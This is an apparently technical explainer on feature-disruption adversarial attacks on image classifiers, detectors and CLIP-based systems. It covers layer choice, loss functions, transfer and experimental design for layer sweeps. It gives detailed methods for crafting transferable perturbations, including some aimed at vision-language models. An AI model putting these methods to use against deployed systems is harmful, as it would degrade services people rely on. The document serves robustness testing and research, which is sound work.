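# Choosing which layer to attack: depth, transfer and strength in feature-disruption attacks on vision models

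## Feature layers, surrogate models and three kinds of transfer

A feature-disruption attack tests how robust a computer vision system is. The tester slightly changes the pixels of ordinary photographs so that one internal layer of a freely available neural network gives a badly wrong output. The tester then feeds the altered images, called adversarial examples, to another network, often one whose internals are secret, and measures how often that network fails. The attack transfers when images computed on one network also cause errors in another.

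The tester's choice of which layer to disrupt has a large effect on the result. The usual advice is based on what the layers of a network are thought to compute, from simple patterns near the input to whole classes near the output.

### How a convolutional classifier builds its features

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Many of the networks in this field were trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classic design is the convolutional network, a chain of layers in which each layer works on the output of the one before. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. It slides every filter across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the result is large wherever the input resembles the filter's pattern. It then sets negative results to zero and, in some layers,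 keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling. The resulting array of numbers is the layer's feature map for that image. (Some papers use the term for the output of a single filter, which others call a channel.) Training adjusts all the filters together until the network labels its training images well.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) analyses an eight-layer network of this type. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer applies 96 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and after pooling its feature map is a 55 by 55 grid with 96 channels. By the end of the fifth layer the grid is 6 by 6 with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers in all. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit takes all the previous layer's outputs as input, and the eighth layer gives one probability per class. Spatial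 detail is lost between the first and fifth layers because each cell in the later grid represents a much larger part of the image.

To find out which patterns activate each channel, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network's operations in reverse and projected the strongest responses back to pixels. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as meshes, and to printed text. Layer 4 responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. When they slightly shifted, rescaled and rotated some images, the first layer's features changed dramatically and the top layer's changed much less.

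This picture of edges, textures, parts and objects should be treated with some caution. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) points out that it depends largely on researchers judging visualisations from their own methods. The layer numbers also don't carry over from one design to another. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) describes an all-convolutional network in which the familiar edge filters appear only in the third layer.

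### Attacking the output and attacking a layer

An adversarial perturbation is the change δ that turns a clean image x into x' = x + δ. The perturbation budget ε caps the size of this change, so |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel and in every colour channel. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 16 lets each value move by about 6% of its range. The tester computes δ on the surrogate, a network whose weights and internal outputs the tester can fully inspect. The target is the network that receives the finished image, and the attack does not use the target's internals. Many papers call the target the victim. They call an attack white-box when the attacker has full access to the target, and black-box when access is limited or absent.

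The standard attack works on the surrogate's output. Write f(x') for the surrogate's prediction, y for the correct label and L(f(x'), y) for the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The tester wants the x' within the budget that makes L as large as possible. Since the surrogate is open, the tester can compute the gradient ∇L, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss. The basic iterative attack takes a small step of size α in that direction and repeats:

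x'ₜ₊₁ = clip( x'ₜ + α · sign(∇L(f(x'ₜ), y)) )

Here "clip" pulls back any pixel value that has overstepped the budget.

An attack on an internal layer uses the same procedure with a different loss. The tester runs the surrogate only as far as the attacked layer l and computes the loss from the feature map fₗ(x'), for instance as the distance between fₗ(x') and the clean image's feature map fₗ(x). A simple distance like this doesn't require the correct label.

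Attacks on a surrogate's output often do little harm to other models, which is a good reason to try attacking something else. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran the basic iterative attack for ten steps with a budget of 16, using ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, as the surrogate. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of the altered images, while VGG-16, another convolutional network, misclassified 36.5%. ViT, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches, misclassified 7.5%.

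Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) proposed an explanation in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*. An output attack pushes the image towards the surrogate's nearest decision boundary, the line between predicted classes, and so depends on details of that network. If the tester instead alters features that represent the data well but aren't specific to the surrogate, other networks should be more likely to fail too. This argument holds only if there are layers whose features are in some sense shared between networks.

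### What Yosinski and colleagues measured

The best-known evidence for such layers comes from an experiment unrelated to attacks. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two equal halves, A and B, each with about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then built hybrid networks by copying the first n layers from network A, giving the remaining layers random weights, and training the result on B. The copied layers were frozen, so training did not change them. If a hybrid classified B as well as a network trained wholly on B, they took this as evidence that the features at layer n were general, at least with respect to B.

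The network trained wholly on B reached 62.5% accuracy. Hybrids with one or two layers from A matched it almost exactly. Accuracy fell slightly with three layers from A and more clearly with four to seven.

A control experiment shows that increasingly specialised features explain only part of the fall in accuracy. Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first n layers of network B into a new network, froze them and retrained the rest on B again. These features were already suited to the task, yet accuracy dropped when the cut came in the middle of the network, most of all after layers 4 and 5. They attributed this drop to co-adaptation. Neighbouring layers that train together come to depend on each other in a fragile way, and retraining the upper layers alone cannot restore this once the lower layers are frozen. When six or seven layers were copied, accuracy was nearly back to normal because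 there was little left to relearn. Broken co-adaptation therefore accounts for most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialised features for most of it at layers 6 and 7.

The losses disappeared when the copied layers could keep learning, a procedure called fine-tuning. Hybrids that started with layers from A then even beat the network trained only on B, by 1.6% on average. Yosinski and colleagues also repeated the frozen experiment with 551 classes of man-made things on one side and 449 natural ones on the other. At the deepest cut, the loss reached 25%, compared with 8% for the random halves, so how general a layer is depends on which two tasks are compared. Each network took nine and a half days to train on the hardware of the time, so the evidence is limited to a few data points per layer, all from one small architecture.

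*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites this work to justify attacking an intermediate layer, on the basis that such layers "presumably extract general features". The "presumably" is appropriate, because Yosinski and colleagues measured whether features can be reused for training, which does not establish whether a perturbation transfers.

In a hybrid, the new upper layers are trained on top of weights copied from network A, whereas an attack's target has its own weights in every layer. Two networks may both contain edge detectors and still respond differently to the same faint noise pattern. The hybrids were also scored on clean images, and those scores don't measure how far a bounded change to the pixels can move a layer's output or how the later layers process that shift. Co-adaptation has no counterpart in an attack because the attacker retrains nothing, so the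 control's dip after layers 4 and 5 is no reason to avoid attacking those layers.

A second gap is in the meaning of "specific". Yosinski and colleagues held the architecture fixed and varied the data, so they mean specific to a task. Inkawhich and colleagues are concerned with features specific to a model. They hypothesize that a network first builds the features needed for the data and then processes them in ways that suit only its own output. A feature could be useless outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes and still be present in every good ImageNet classifier. Whether this distinction matters to the tester depends on the target.

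### Cross-model, cross-domain and cross-task transfer

In cross-model transfer, the target has a different architecture from the surrogate but the same training data and labels. The ResNet-50 images that VGG-16 misclassified are an example. *NAT* (2025) presents an attack computed on VGG-16 and reports results against 41 ImageNet networks: 16 convolutional networks, 7 transformers and 18 hybrid or efficiency-oriented designs.

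In cross-domain transfer, the target is still a classifier, but it was trained on different images and labels. Zhang and colleagues used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers that distinguish 200 species of bird, 196 models of car or 100 types of aircraft. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10, the basic version of their attack cut the accuracy of one ResNet-50 bird classifier from 87% to 33%, even though both its architecture and its training data differed from the surrogate's. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of faked media, separates these changes into four cases: nothing differs, only the architecture differs, only the dataset differs, or both differ. A tester who runs only the last case cannot tell which difference weakened an attack.

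In cross-task transfer, the target model produces a different kind of output from the surrogate. In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) computed perturbations on ordinary classifiers and tested them on object detectors, which draw boxes around things, and on segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They argued that a loss defined on class labels is a poor guide to attacking such targets, and that low-level features are what the networks are most likely to share. Because a detector has no single label to get wrong, they measured the damage with mean average precision for boxes and, for pixel labels, the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

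The target's output may also be text. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed a single perturbation on several versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and used it against systems that describe images or answer questions about them. Many of these systems contain a CLIP image encoder, so the surrogate and target can be similar despite their different outputs.

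Authors use these names differently. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses "cross-dataset" for what Zhang and colleagues call "cross-domain" transfer. Wang and colleagues use "cross-domain" when both the task and the image content change. Before comparing two published figures, it helps to check what differed between the surrogate and the target in each case.

### The trade-off as a hypothesis, and two meanings of strength

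The common view of attack depth is that early layers compute features nearly all vision networks share, so disrupting them should affect every kind of target, but only weakly. Disrupting late layers should have a stronger effect, but only within the surrogate's own task. The best layer to attack should therefore move towards the input as the target becomes less like the surrogate. If the same layer were best against an ImageNet classifier, a bird classifier and an object detector, that would be evidence against this view.

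Neither claim follows from what the layers compute. A small budget limits how far an attack can move the first feature maps, and Zeiler and Fergus saw that the top of the network is less sensitive to small alterations of the image. These are reasons to expect early attacks to be weak, but later layers can also amplify a disturbance. Inkawhich and colleagues found that attacks on the earliest layers they tested caused many errors in other classifiers but seldom produced the wrong class the attack aimed for. An attack can therefore have a high error rate and a low targeted success rate, which is the share of images that the target classifier assigns to the class the attacker chose.

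"Strength" is also ambiguous because it can mean damage to the surrogate or damage to the target. One can fall while the other rises, even when the layer stays the same. When Wang and colleagues ran the output attack with one large step instead of ten small ones, the error rate on the surrogate fell from 99.6% to 49.2%, but the error rates on the targets rose, from 36.5% to 54.6% for VGG-16 and from 7.5% to 11.9% for ViT.

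The same split appears with depth. The surrogate-optimal layer is the one whose attack does the most damage to the surrogate, and the transfer-optimal layer is the one whose attack does the most damage to a given target or set of targets. In experiments by Inkawhich and colleagues, attacks on the last layers disturbed the surrogate's final layers most but did not reliably do the same in the targets, and the targeted attacks that transferred best came from intermediate layers. A tester who tries each layer only on the surrogate may therefore choose the wrong one for transfer. *NAT* notes that two earlier feature attacks avoided this by using additional networks to tune the choice of layer. This requires suitable stand-ins for the target.

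## Choosing the loss applied at the attacked layer

An internal layer outputs an array of numbers that, unlike a classifier's output, cannot be marked right or wrong, so the tester has to choose a loss that defines a bad response at that layer. The right loss depends on the layer's depth, because one that works well in the middle of a network may have little to act on near the input or the output.

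### The four main losses

Let a and a' be the attacked layer's feature maps for the clean and perturbed images, each written as a list of n numbers. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Loss | Formula | The attack makes it | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | ‖a' − a‖² | larger | none |
| Cosine similarity | (a · a') / (‖a‖ ‖a'‖) | smaller | none |
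| Dispersion | Std(a'), the standard deviation of the n entries | smaller | none |
| Auxiliary classifier | g_c(a'), the estimated probability that the features belong to class c | larger for a chosen wrong class, smaller for the correct one | labelled training images and a choice of class |

The distance loss measures how far the features move, but not in which direction. Suppose a layer has four features, with values (4, 3, 1, 0). Raising the first to 5.9 gives the same distance as lowering it to 2.1, although a class that depends on that feature gains from one change and loses from the other. The size of the change does seem to matter: *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* (2022) reports that larger changes in a middle layer correlated with higher success rates against other networks. But the attack in that paper also steers the features in a chosen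 direction, as does the projection loss of the Intermediate Level Attack, so the correlation doesn't show that size alone is enough.

Because the distance loss adds up squared changes, changing one number by 10 counts as much as changing a hundred numbers by 1 each. An attack can therefore score well by disrupting very few features. *NAT* examined images from an attack that used this loss on a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels. About 424 channels were largely unaffected, and the eight most disrupted ones all responded to similar circular textures. *NAT* instead applies the distance loss to one channel at a time. This raised the average error rate on 16 convolutional targets from 71.5% to 84.0% when a separate network, DenseNet-121, was used to select the channels.

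Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two feature maps and ignores their lengths. If the features double from (4, 3, 1, 0) to (8, 6, 2, 0), the distance between the two is 5.1, but their cosine similarity is still 1. A classifier that ranks classes by weighted sums of these features, without bias terms, would give the same ranking. An attack can therefore increase the distance loss without getting closer to changing the prediction, whereas scaling the features this way has no effect on the cosine loss.

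At the clean image, the squared distance is at its minimum and the cosine similarity is at its maximum, so both losses have zero gradient there. An attack that adjusts the pixels of a single image therefore has to start from a slightly noisy copy, because otherwise its first step has no direction.

Hu, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared three of the losses under the same conditions in *As Firm As Their Foundations*. They computed perturbations on a CLIP image encoder, attacking all its layers together with a budget of 8. Their cosine loss adds up the similarities for each image patch, so the attack has to change every region. The targets were systems built on CLIP: SAN, which labels pixels; Detic, which draws boxes; and LLaVA, which answers questions about images. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

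| Target and measure | Clean images | Dispersion | Distance | Patch-wise cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN, overlap with the correct regions (%) | 54.1 | 49.1 | 34.3 | 6.1 |
| Detic, average precision on its base classes | 51.1 | 47.5 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| LLaVA, accuracy (%) | 54.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 37.6 |

The advantage of the cosine loss depends partly on the surrogate. CLIP's training compares images with captions by cosine similarity, so the direction of its features probably encodes much of their meaning. When Hu and colleagues switched to encoders of the same architecture trained for classification, the cosine loss's lead over the distance loss on selected segmentation targets shrank from 23 points to about 11. Treating the whole feature map as a single vector also weakened the cosine attack, though it still beat the other two losses. The dispersion results need some caution because the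 text describes an attack that lowers the standard deviation, but the printed formula has a minus sign that would raise it by the convention of the other losses.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) introduced the dispersion loss in *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. They reasoned that low contrast makes objects in a photograph hard to recognise, and that the same might hold for a feature map. The loss is lowest when all entries of the feature map are equal. It doesn't use the clean feature map, and its gradient is normally non-zero at the clean image, so the attack can start there.

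The auxiliary classifier is the only one of the four that requires extra training. Inkawhich and colleagues attached a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units to the attacked layer and trained it to tell whether the features came from one particular class. A tester needs one such network for each class and layer, so they ran most of their experiments with 10 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To make a target predict class t, the basic attack raises g_t(a'). Two variants add a second term:

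λ g_t(a') − (1 − λ) g_s(a')

g_t(a') + η ‖a' − a‖ / ‖a‖

The first variant also lowers the probability of the image's correct class s, so it needs the image's label. The second also rewards distance from the clean image's features. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, VGG-19 as the target and the same attacked layer throughout, the basic loss had a targeted success rate of 15.5%. The first variant reached 21.7% and the second 29.0%, while a standard attack on the surrogate's output reached 1.4%. The first variant had the higher overall error rate, however, at 91.9% compared with 81.2% for the second. The better loss therefore depends on whether the tester wants any error or a particular one.

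For attacks that only need to cause an error, the auxiliary classifier may not be worth using. When Inkawhich and colleagues attacked from DenseNet-121 without choosing a wrong class, the distance term alone did slightly better than the losses that used the classifier. A targeted attack can also work without labels if the tester has a picture of the desired class. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses cosine similarity to move the perturbed image's features towards those of such a picture.

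### Optimising each image or training a generator

A tester can minimise or maximise any of these losses in two ways. A per-image attack repeats the gradient steps for every photograph: Inkawhich and colleagues used 10 steps, Lu and colleagues 100 in their main experiments, and Hu and colleagues 250. A generator attack does most of the computation in advance. The tester trains a second network, G, to turn clean images into perturbed ones that do well on the loss. For the cosine loss of Zhang and colleagues, training looks for the generator weights θ that minimise the average of

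cos( fₗ(x'), fₗ(x) ), where x' = clip( G_θ(x), x − ε, x + ε )

The surrogate's weights stay fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues trained each generator for one epoch on ImageNet's training images. Attacking a new image then takes one forward pass through G, with no gradients and no further use of the surrogate.

Published comparisons of generators and per-image attacks often change the loss as well as the method, so it is hard to say which method is stronger. Zhang and colleagues used VGG-16 as the surrogate against nine classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, whose accuracy on clean images averaged 91%. Their generator, trained with a cosine loss, cut the average to 51%, while a per-image dispersion attack cut it to 86%. On seven ImageNet classifiers, including the surrogate, a per-image attack on the surrogate's output, using momentum and random image transformations, was stronger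 than the generator. It cut average accuracy to 18.6%, compared with 24.9% for the generator.

Comparisons between generators have similar problems. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a generator trained on the distance loss was one of the two most successful against standard convolutional networks. *NAT* compared that generator with one trained on the cosine loss. The distance generator caused a higher average error rate on convolutional targets (71.5% to 64.8%), while the cosine generator caused a higher rate on transformers (18.9% to 15.5%). On the nine bird, car and aircraft classifiers they were almost level, leaving accuracies of 50.1% and 50.9%. But the two generators attacked different layers of VGG-16, so the choice of layer could also have contributed to the gaps. Results also vary with the random seed. When Zhang and colleagues trained their generator with five different seeds,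 the accuracy of one aircraft classifier had a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

A generator's effectiveness also depends on its training images. Zhang and colleagues trained one on only 5,794 bird photographs, with a bird classifier as the surrogate. Under its attack, a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images, kept 82.6% accuracy, compared with between 57% and 72% under their ImageNet generators. According to *NAT*, generators trained on distance or cosine loss also tend to add nearly the same pattern to every photograph.

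Per-image attacks are usually more practical for comparing many layers, because a generator must be retrained for each layer. *NAT* used only a single layer because of the compute that training requires. A generator makes more sense once the tester has chosen a layer and has many images to perturb.

### How depth limits a loss

At the first layer, the pixel budget caps all four losses. If no pixel changes by more than ε, a filter's weighted sum can change by at most ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For example, if a filter subtracts one pixel from its neighbour, an edge from black to white gives a response of 255, and a budget of 16 can shift that response by at most 32. Filter positions also overlap, so the best pixel change for one position may be the wrong one for the next. Setting negative values to zero or keeping the largest value in a neighbourhood can't make the change bigger.

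Later layers can amplify a change. If the absolute weights of every unit add up to 3 in each of two successive layers, a change can grow up to ninefold through both. Growth that large requires the signs of the incoming changes to match the signs of the weights. Otherwise, the changes partly cancel. An attack on a deeper layer computes its gradient through all the preceding layers, so it can search for pixel changes that grow in this way. The gradient of an attack on an early layer doesn't include the later layers, although its changes may still grow there by chance.

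Inkawhich and colleagues used their auxiliary classifiers to follow perturbations through the networks. Attacks on early layers raised the probability of the chosen class in those layers, but the effect faded in deeper ones. Since these attacks still caused many errors, the researchers concluded that the networks amplified the perturbations without preserving their resemblance to the chosen class.

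Near the output, the features mainly separate the surrogate's own labels. A distance loss on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier rewards changes in ImageNet class scores, and Zhang and colleagues avoided that layer because they expected a loss there to overfit to ImageNet. The auxiliary classifier has a related problem, as Inkawhich and colleagues found that its predictions agreed only loosely with the surrogate's output at early layers but closely at late ones. Attacking a late layer is therefore much like an ordinary attack on the output.

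Lu and colleagues' dispersion attack reduced the standard deviation of VGG-16's features less at the first and last layers than in the middle. They attribute the smaller drop at the early layers to the pixel budget, and at the late layers to a standard deviation that is already small before the attack. Because features differ in scale between layers, the raw value of a loss is a poor way to compare layers. Dividing the distance by ‖a‖, as Inkawhich and colleagues do, removes the difference in scale but still doesn't measure damage to a target.

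### A worked illustration of the trade-off

A loss can trade some efficiency on one task for damage to another, as an invented example shows. The four features are again (4, 3, 1, 0). The correct class's score is the first feature, and a rival class's score is the sum of the third and fourth. A second task uses only the second feature. Before the attack, the correct class scores 4, the rival scores 1, and the second task's value is 3.

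The dispersion loss moves every feature towards their mean, which is 2. When the features have moved a fraction t of the way, the correct class has a score of 4 − 2t and the rival has 1 + 3t, so the scores are equal at t = 0.6. An attack aimed only at the classes would instead move the features along the direction (−1, 0, 1, 1). After s steps, this lowers the correct score to 4 − s and raises the rival's to 1 + 2s, so the scores are equal at s = 1.

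| | Start | Towards the mean | Along the class direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | (4, 3, 1, 0) | (2.8, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2) | (3, 3, 2, 1) |
| Correct class | 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Rival class | 1 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Second task | 3 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Length of the change | 0 | about 1.90 | about 1.73 |

The class attack reaches the class boundary, beyond which the label flips, with the shortest possible change, of length √3, and leaves the second task unaffected. The dispersion attack, which moves the features towards the mean, needs a change about 10% longer to reach the boundary and reduces the second task's reading by a fifth. If the change were limited to a length of 1.8, the class attack would still flip the label, but the dispersion attack would only disturb the second task.

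This example illustrates the trade-off but doesn't prove that it occurs in real networks. The result depends on which features each task uses. If the second task used the third feature, the class attack would disturb it more, raising its reading from 1 to 2, while the dispersion attack would raise it only to 1.6. The example also lets the attacker change the four features freely, whereas a real attacker can only change pixels.

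### Why lower dispersion might harm any task

Lu and colleagues give a general argument for the dispersion loss. Suppose that some later activation y is a weighted sum of the attacked layer's features, y = w · a, where w is a list of weights. This is a linear readout. It could be the score of a class or any other quantity that a task relies on. A small step that lowers the standard deviation changes the features to

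a' ≈ a − α (a − ā) / ((n − 1) Std(a))

Here α is the size of the step and ā is the mean of the features, which the formula subtracts from every entry. The fraction is the gradient of the standard deviation as Jia and colleagues give it. Lu and colleagues print a different constant, which doesn't affect the direction. Multiplying the change by the weights gives the effect on the activation:

Δy = −α Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

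When the larger weights tend to be on the larger features, the covariance Cov(w, a) is positive and the activation drops, whatever the task. In the worked example, it is positive for the correct class and the second task, whose readings fall, and negative for the rival, whose score rises.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the attack always reduces an activation that is large for natural images. This claim is too strong even for a linear readout, because an activation can be large without a positive covariance. If the four features have weights (1, 1, 1, 1.5), the activation starts at 8, larger than any other in the example, and rises to 8.6 when the features move to (2.8, 2.4, 1.6, 1.2). These weights are also closer in angle to the features than those of the second task, whose reading falls. Whether the activation falls depends on the covariance, which compares each entry with its mean.

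A lower score for the correct class doesn't guarantee an error either, because a rival class still has to score higher. If the rival class in the example used only the third feature, the two scores would not be equal until all four features were equal.

Assuming a linear readout is reasonable for the features that feed the final layer of a classifier, because the class scores are weighted sums of those features plus constants. It is much less reasonable for the layer that Lu and colleagues chose in VGG-16, because nine more layers of weights follow it, with non-linear steps in between. For a very small change, one can still treat the rest of the network as linear and replace w with the gradient of y with respect to the features. But a large activation then gives even less reason to expect a positive covariance.

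Larger changes can also switch units on or off. Suppose a later unit outputs the fourth feature minus 1, or zero if that is negative. The feature starts at 0, so the unit is off and its gradient is zero. The small-step formula therefore predicts no effect, but the unit turns on when the feature rises past 1 to reach 1.2.

The derivation also assumes that the features move exactly along the gradient of the standard deviation, but the attack can only change them through the pixels and the earlier layers. If J is the matrix that gives the effect of a small pixel change on the features, and d is the gradient of the standard deviation with respect to the features, then a plain gradient step on the pixels moves the features along −JJᵀd, which generally isn't the same direction as −d. For small enough steps the dispersion still can't rise, but the activation y changes in proportion to −w · (JJᵀd),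 which can be positive even when Cov(w, a) is positive. Lu and colleagues replace this matrix with a single number, the network's sensitivity, which hides the problem.

A tester can check the small-step prediction on the surrogate by computing a later activation's gradient with respect to the attacked features and its covariance with them. The tester cannot tell from this check whether the attack transfers, because the target has its own features and readouts.

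## Setting up a layer sweep

A layer sweep directly tests which depth produces perturbations that transfer. The tester runs one attack at several layers and scores the perturbed images on other networks. The comparison is fair only if the attacked layer is all that changes between runs. Several common settings break that condition without causing a visible error.

### The procedure in order

1. List the candidate layers, taking the output of each block. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, every block adds its result to its own input, so part of the signal bypasses the layers inside the block. The block's output contains both parts. VGG-16 has no such shortcuts, and its pooling layers are natural places to stop.
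2. Fix the perturbation budget and the images.
3. Run the attack at every layer with the same loss, step size and starting noise, until further steps no longer change the damage to the targets.
4. Perturb the same images with random noise of a similar size, as a control.
5. Score every target on the clean images, the noisy images and the images from each layer.
6. Choose the layer on one set of images and report its result on another.

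The budget has to stay fixed because attacks don't all weaken at the same rate. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 attacks at budgets of 16 and 8. When they halved the budget, one feature attack's success rate against DenseNet-121 fell from 96.7% to 82.7%, while another's fell from 61.8% to 27.7%, so the gap between them grew from 35 points to 55. Gaps between layers could also change with the budget.

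A sweep over 10 layers, with 1,000 images and 100 steps per attack, takes 1,000,000 forward and backward passes through the surrogate, counted per image. At an assumed speed of 500 images a second, that is about 33 minutes. The actual time is somewhat lower, because attacking an early layer doesn't require running the later ones. Scoring adds only 10,000 forward passes per target.

A sweep that trains a generator for each layer takes much more compute. Zhang and colleagues trained each generator on about 1.2 million images, so a sweep of ten layers would take about 12 million passes through both the generator and the surrogate. Repeating each layer with five seeds would raise that to about 60 million.

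### Starting away from the clean image

The distance and cosine losses have zero gradient at the clean image, so an attack that uses them needs a random start. Without one, the sign of the gradient is zero at every step and the pixels never change. This fault is easy to recognise because the targets keep their clean scores whichever layer is attacked, and the largest pixel change is 0.

Rounding errors can hide a zero gradient at the start of the attack. If the software computes the two feature maps slightly differently, the gradient contains tiny non-zero values, and the sign step turns each of them into a full-sized pixel change. The attack then starts in an arbitrary direction that the tester may not be able to reproduce.

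Zhao and colleagues' general formula for feature attacks starts at the clean image and maximises the feature distance, so an attack that followed it literally would never change the image. Some of the attacks they tested avoid this problem. One starts from the result of an output attack, another adds the output loss to the feature loss, and a third moves the features towards those of a different image.

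Random starting noise that changes each pixel by one level is normally enough to produce a gradient. Because the result then depends partly on the noise, the tester should use the same noise for every layer and then repeat the sweep with new noise.

### Matching the noise control

Random noise shows how much damage any change of a given size would do. If images made by attacking an early layer harm the target models no more than the noisy images do, disrupting that layer's features added nothing.

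Noise matched to the attack only by budget may be too weak a control. Uniform noise between −16 and 16 has a typical change (root mean square) of 16/√3, or about 9 levels, but attacks usually push more pixels to the limit. At a budget of 16, Zhao and colleagues measured an average signal-to-noise ratio of 28.1 decibels for a plain output attack, or a typical change of about 10 levels. The ratios for their five feature attacks correspond to about 12 or 13 levels. A fairer control for an attack of that size would randomly raise or lower every pixel value by 12.

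Recording the typical perturbation size for every layer is useful, because an attack on one layer may do more damage than attacks on neighbouring layers simply by using more of the perturbation budget.

### Running every layer to convergence

The number and size of the steps can matter more than the choice of attack. Lu and colleagues ran several output attacks on VGG-16 at two settings and tested the resulting images on YOLOv3, an object detector. The scores below are mean average precision on the COCO dataset, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

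| Attack on VGG-16 | 20 steps of size 1 | 100 steps of size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain output attack | 33.5 | 21.6 |
| Output attack with momentum | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| Dispersion attack on a middle layer | not reported | 19.8 |

The longer setting cut the plain attack's score by 11.9 points. Compared with the short run, the dispersion attack looks 13.7 points better than the plain one. At equal settings its lead is 1.8 points, and the momentum attack is slightly ahead of it. (The dispersion attack kept its lead on the other four detectors.)

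Both settings changed at once, so we can't separate the effect of more steps from that of larger steps using this table. But the short run certainly left little room to correct a bad step. With a budget of 16, twenty steps of size 1 take a pixel to its limit only if at least 18 of them go in the same direction. Steps of size 4 can reach the limit in four moves, leaving many more to reverse a bad choice.

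In a layer sweep, if the loss at one layer takes longer to converge than at another, a short run favours the faster layer, even if both get the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate on the target models against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the last step, the attack hasn't converged. If it has peaked and started to fall, the attack is overfitting to the surrogate.

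Their attacks with momentum converged within 10 steps and sometimes became weaker after that, so they ran those attacks for 10 steps and the feature attacks for 50. Lu and colleagues saw no such decline on object detectors when they compared 20, 100 and 500 steps. Results on one kind of target therefore don't reliably predict results on another, and the tester should plot attack strength against step count for each.

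Published evaluations use different step counts. Wang and colleagues gave all their iterative untargeted attacks 10 steps, including the feature attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, a feature attack that weights each feature by its importance to the surrogate's prediction fooled Inception-v3 on 40.2% of images in their benchmark and 88.4% in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks also used different images, so the step count may explain only part of the gap. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study of commercial vision services, warns that its conclusions about attack algorithms apply only to the settings it used, and a ranking of layers needs the same caveat.

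The update rule can also favour some layers. A sign-based step moves each pixel by the same amount, however large the gradient is. Lu and colleagues' printed algorithm subtracts the raw gradient instead, so a layer with larger feature values can produce larger steps, and the sweep then partly compares step sizes.

### How large a gap between layers has to be

Attack results for two layers can differ by chance, and they vary more for generators than for per-image attacks. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their generator with different seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy ranged from 0.24 points for a CIFAR-10 classifier to 1.86 points for the aircraft classifier. The aircraft classifier's accuracy was between 57.4% and 62.0%, even though the attacked layer stayed the same.

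When a tester trains one generator per layer, the difference between two layers has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run. For the aircraft classifier this is 2.6 points, so a gap of less than about 5 points means little. For CIFAR-10, a gap of 0.7 points would be notable. Training five generators per layer reduces the aircraft classifier's standard deviation for the difference to about 1.2 points.

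Per-image attacks vary less between runs. When Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments five times on 1,000 images, 16 of the 23 attacks gave identical results every time, and the success rates of the other seven had standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.3 points. The 16 include all five generator attacks, so Zhao and colleagues evidently reused the trained generators and didn't measure the variation from retraining.

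Identical results on the same images don't show how the layers would compare on other images. The tester can estimate the uncertainty in that comparison by counting the images on which the attack succeeds at only one of the two layers. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 60 fool the target only when the attack uses layer A and 40 only when it uses layer B. Layer A leads by 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. With separate sets of 1,000 images for each layer and success rates near 50%, the standard error would have been about 2.2 points, which is a good reason to use the same images at every layer.

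### Putting different tasks on one scale

Accuracy, average precision and pixel overlap have different starting points, so a loss of 10 points doesn't mean the same thing for each. A simple common scale is the fraction of clean performance lost:

damage = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score

Zhang and colleagues' VGG-16 generator cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 57.4%, a drop of 36.4 points, or 39% of its clean accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' comparison of loss functions on CLIP, the cosine attack lowered the object detector Detic's score by 31.0 points, a smaller drop in points but 61% of its clean score. These were different attacks on different surrogates, so the figures only illustrate the scale.

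The formula needs an adjustment for tasks where random guessing scores well above zero. Average precision has no comparable chance score, but a ten-class classifier that guesses at random is right 10% of the time. Subtracting this 10% from the clean score in the denominator raises the measured damage to the CIFAR-10 classifier from 39% to 43%.

A success rate, the share of images that the target gets wrong, can include images it already got wrong before the attack. Zhao and colleagues used 5,000 photographs that four convolutional networks classified correctly, but ViT classified only 94.7% of them correctly before the attack. Under the plain output attack, ViT misclassified 21.2%, so its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 78.8%, a relative loss of 17%.

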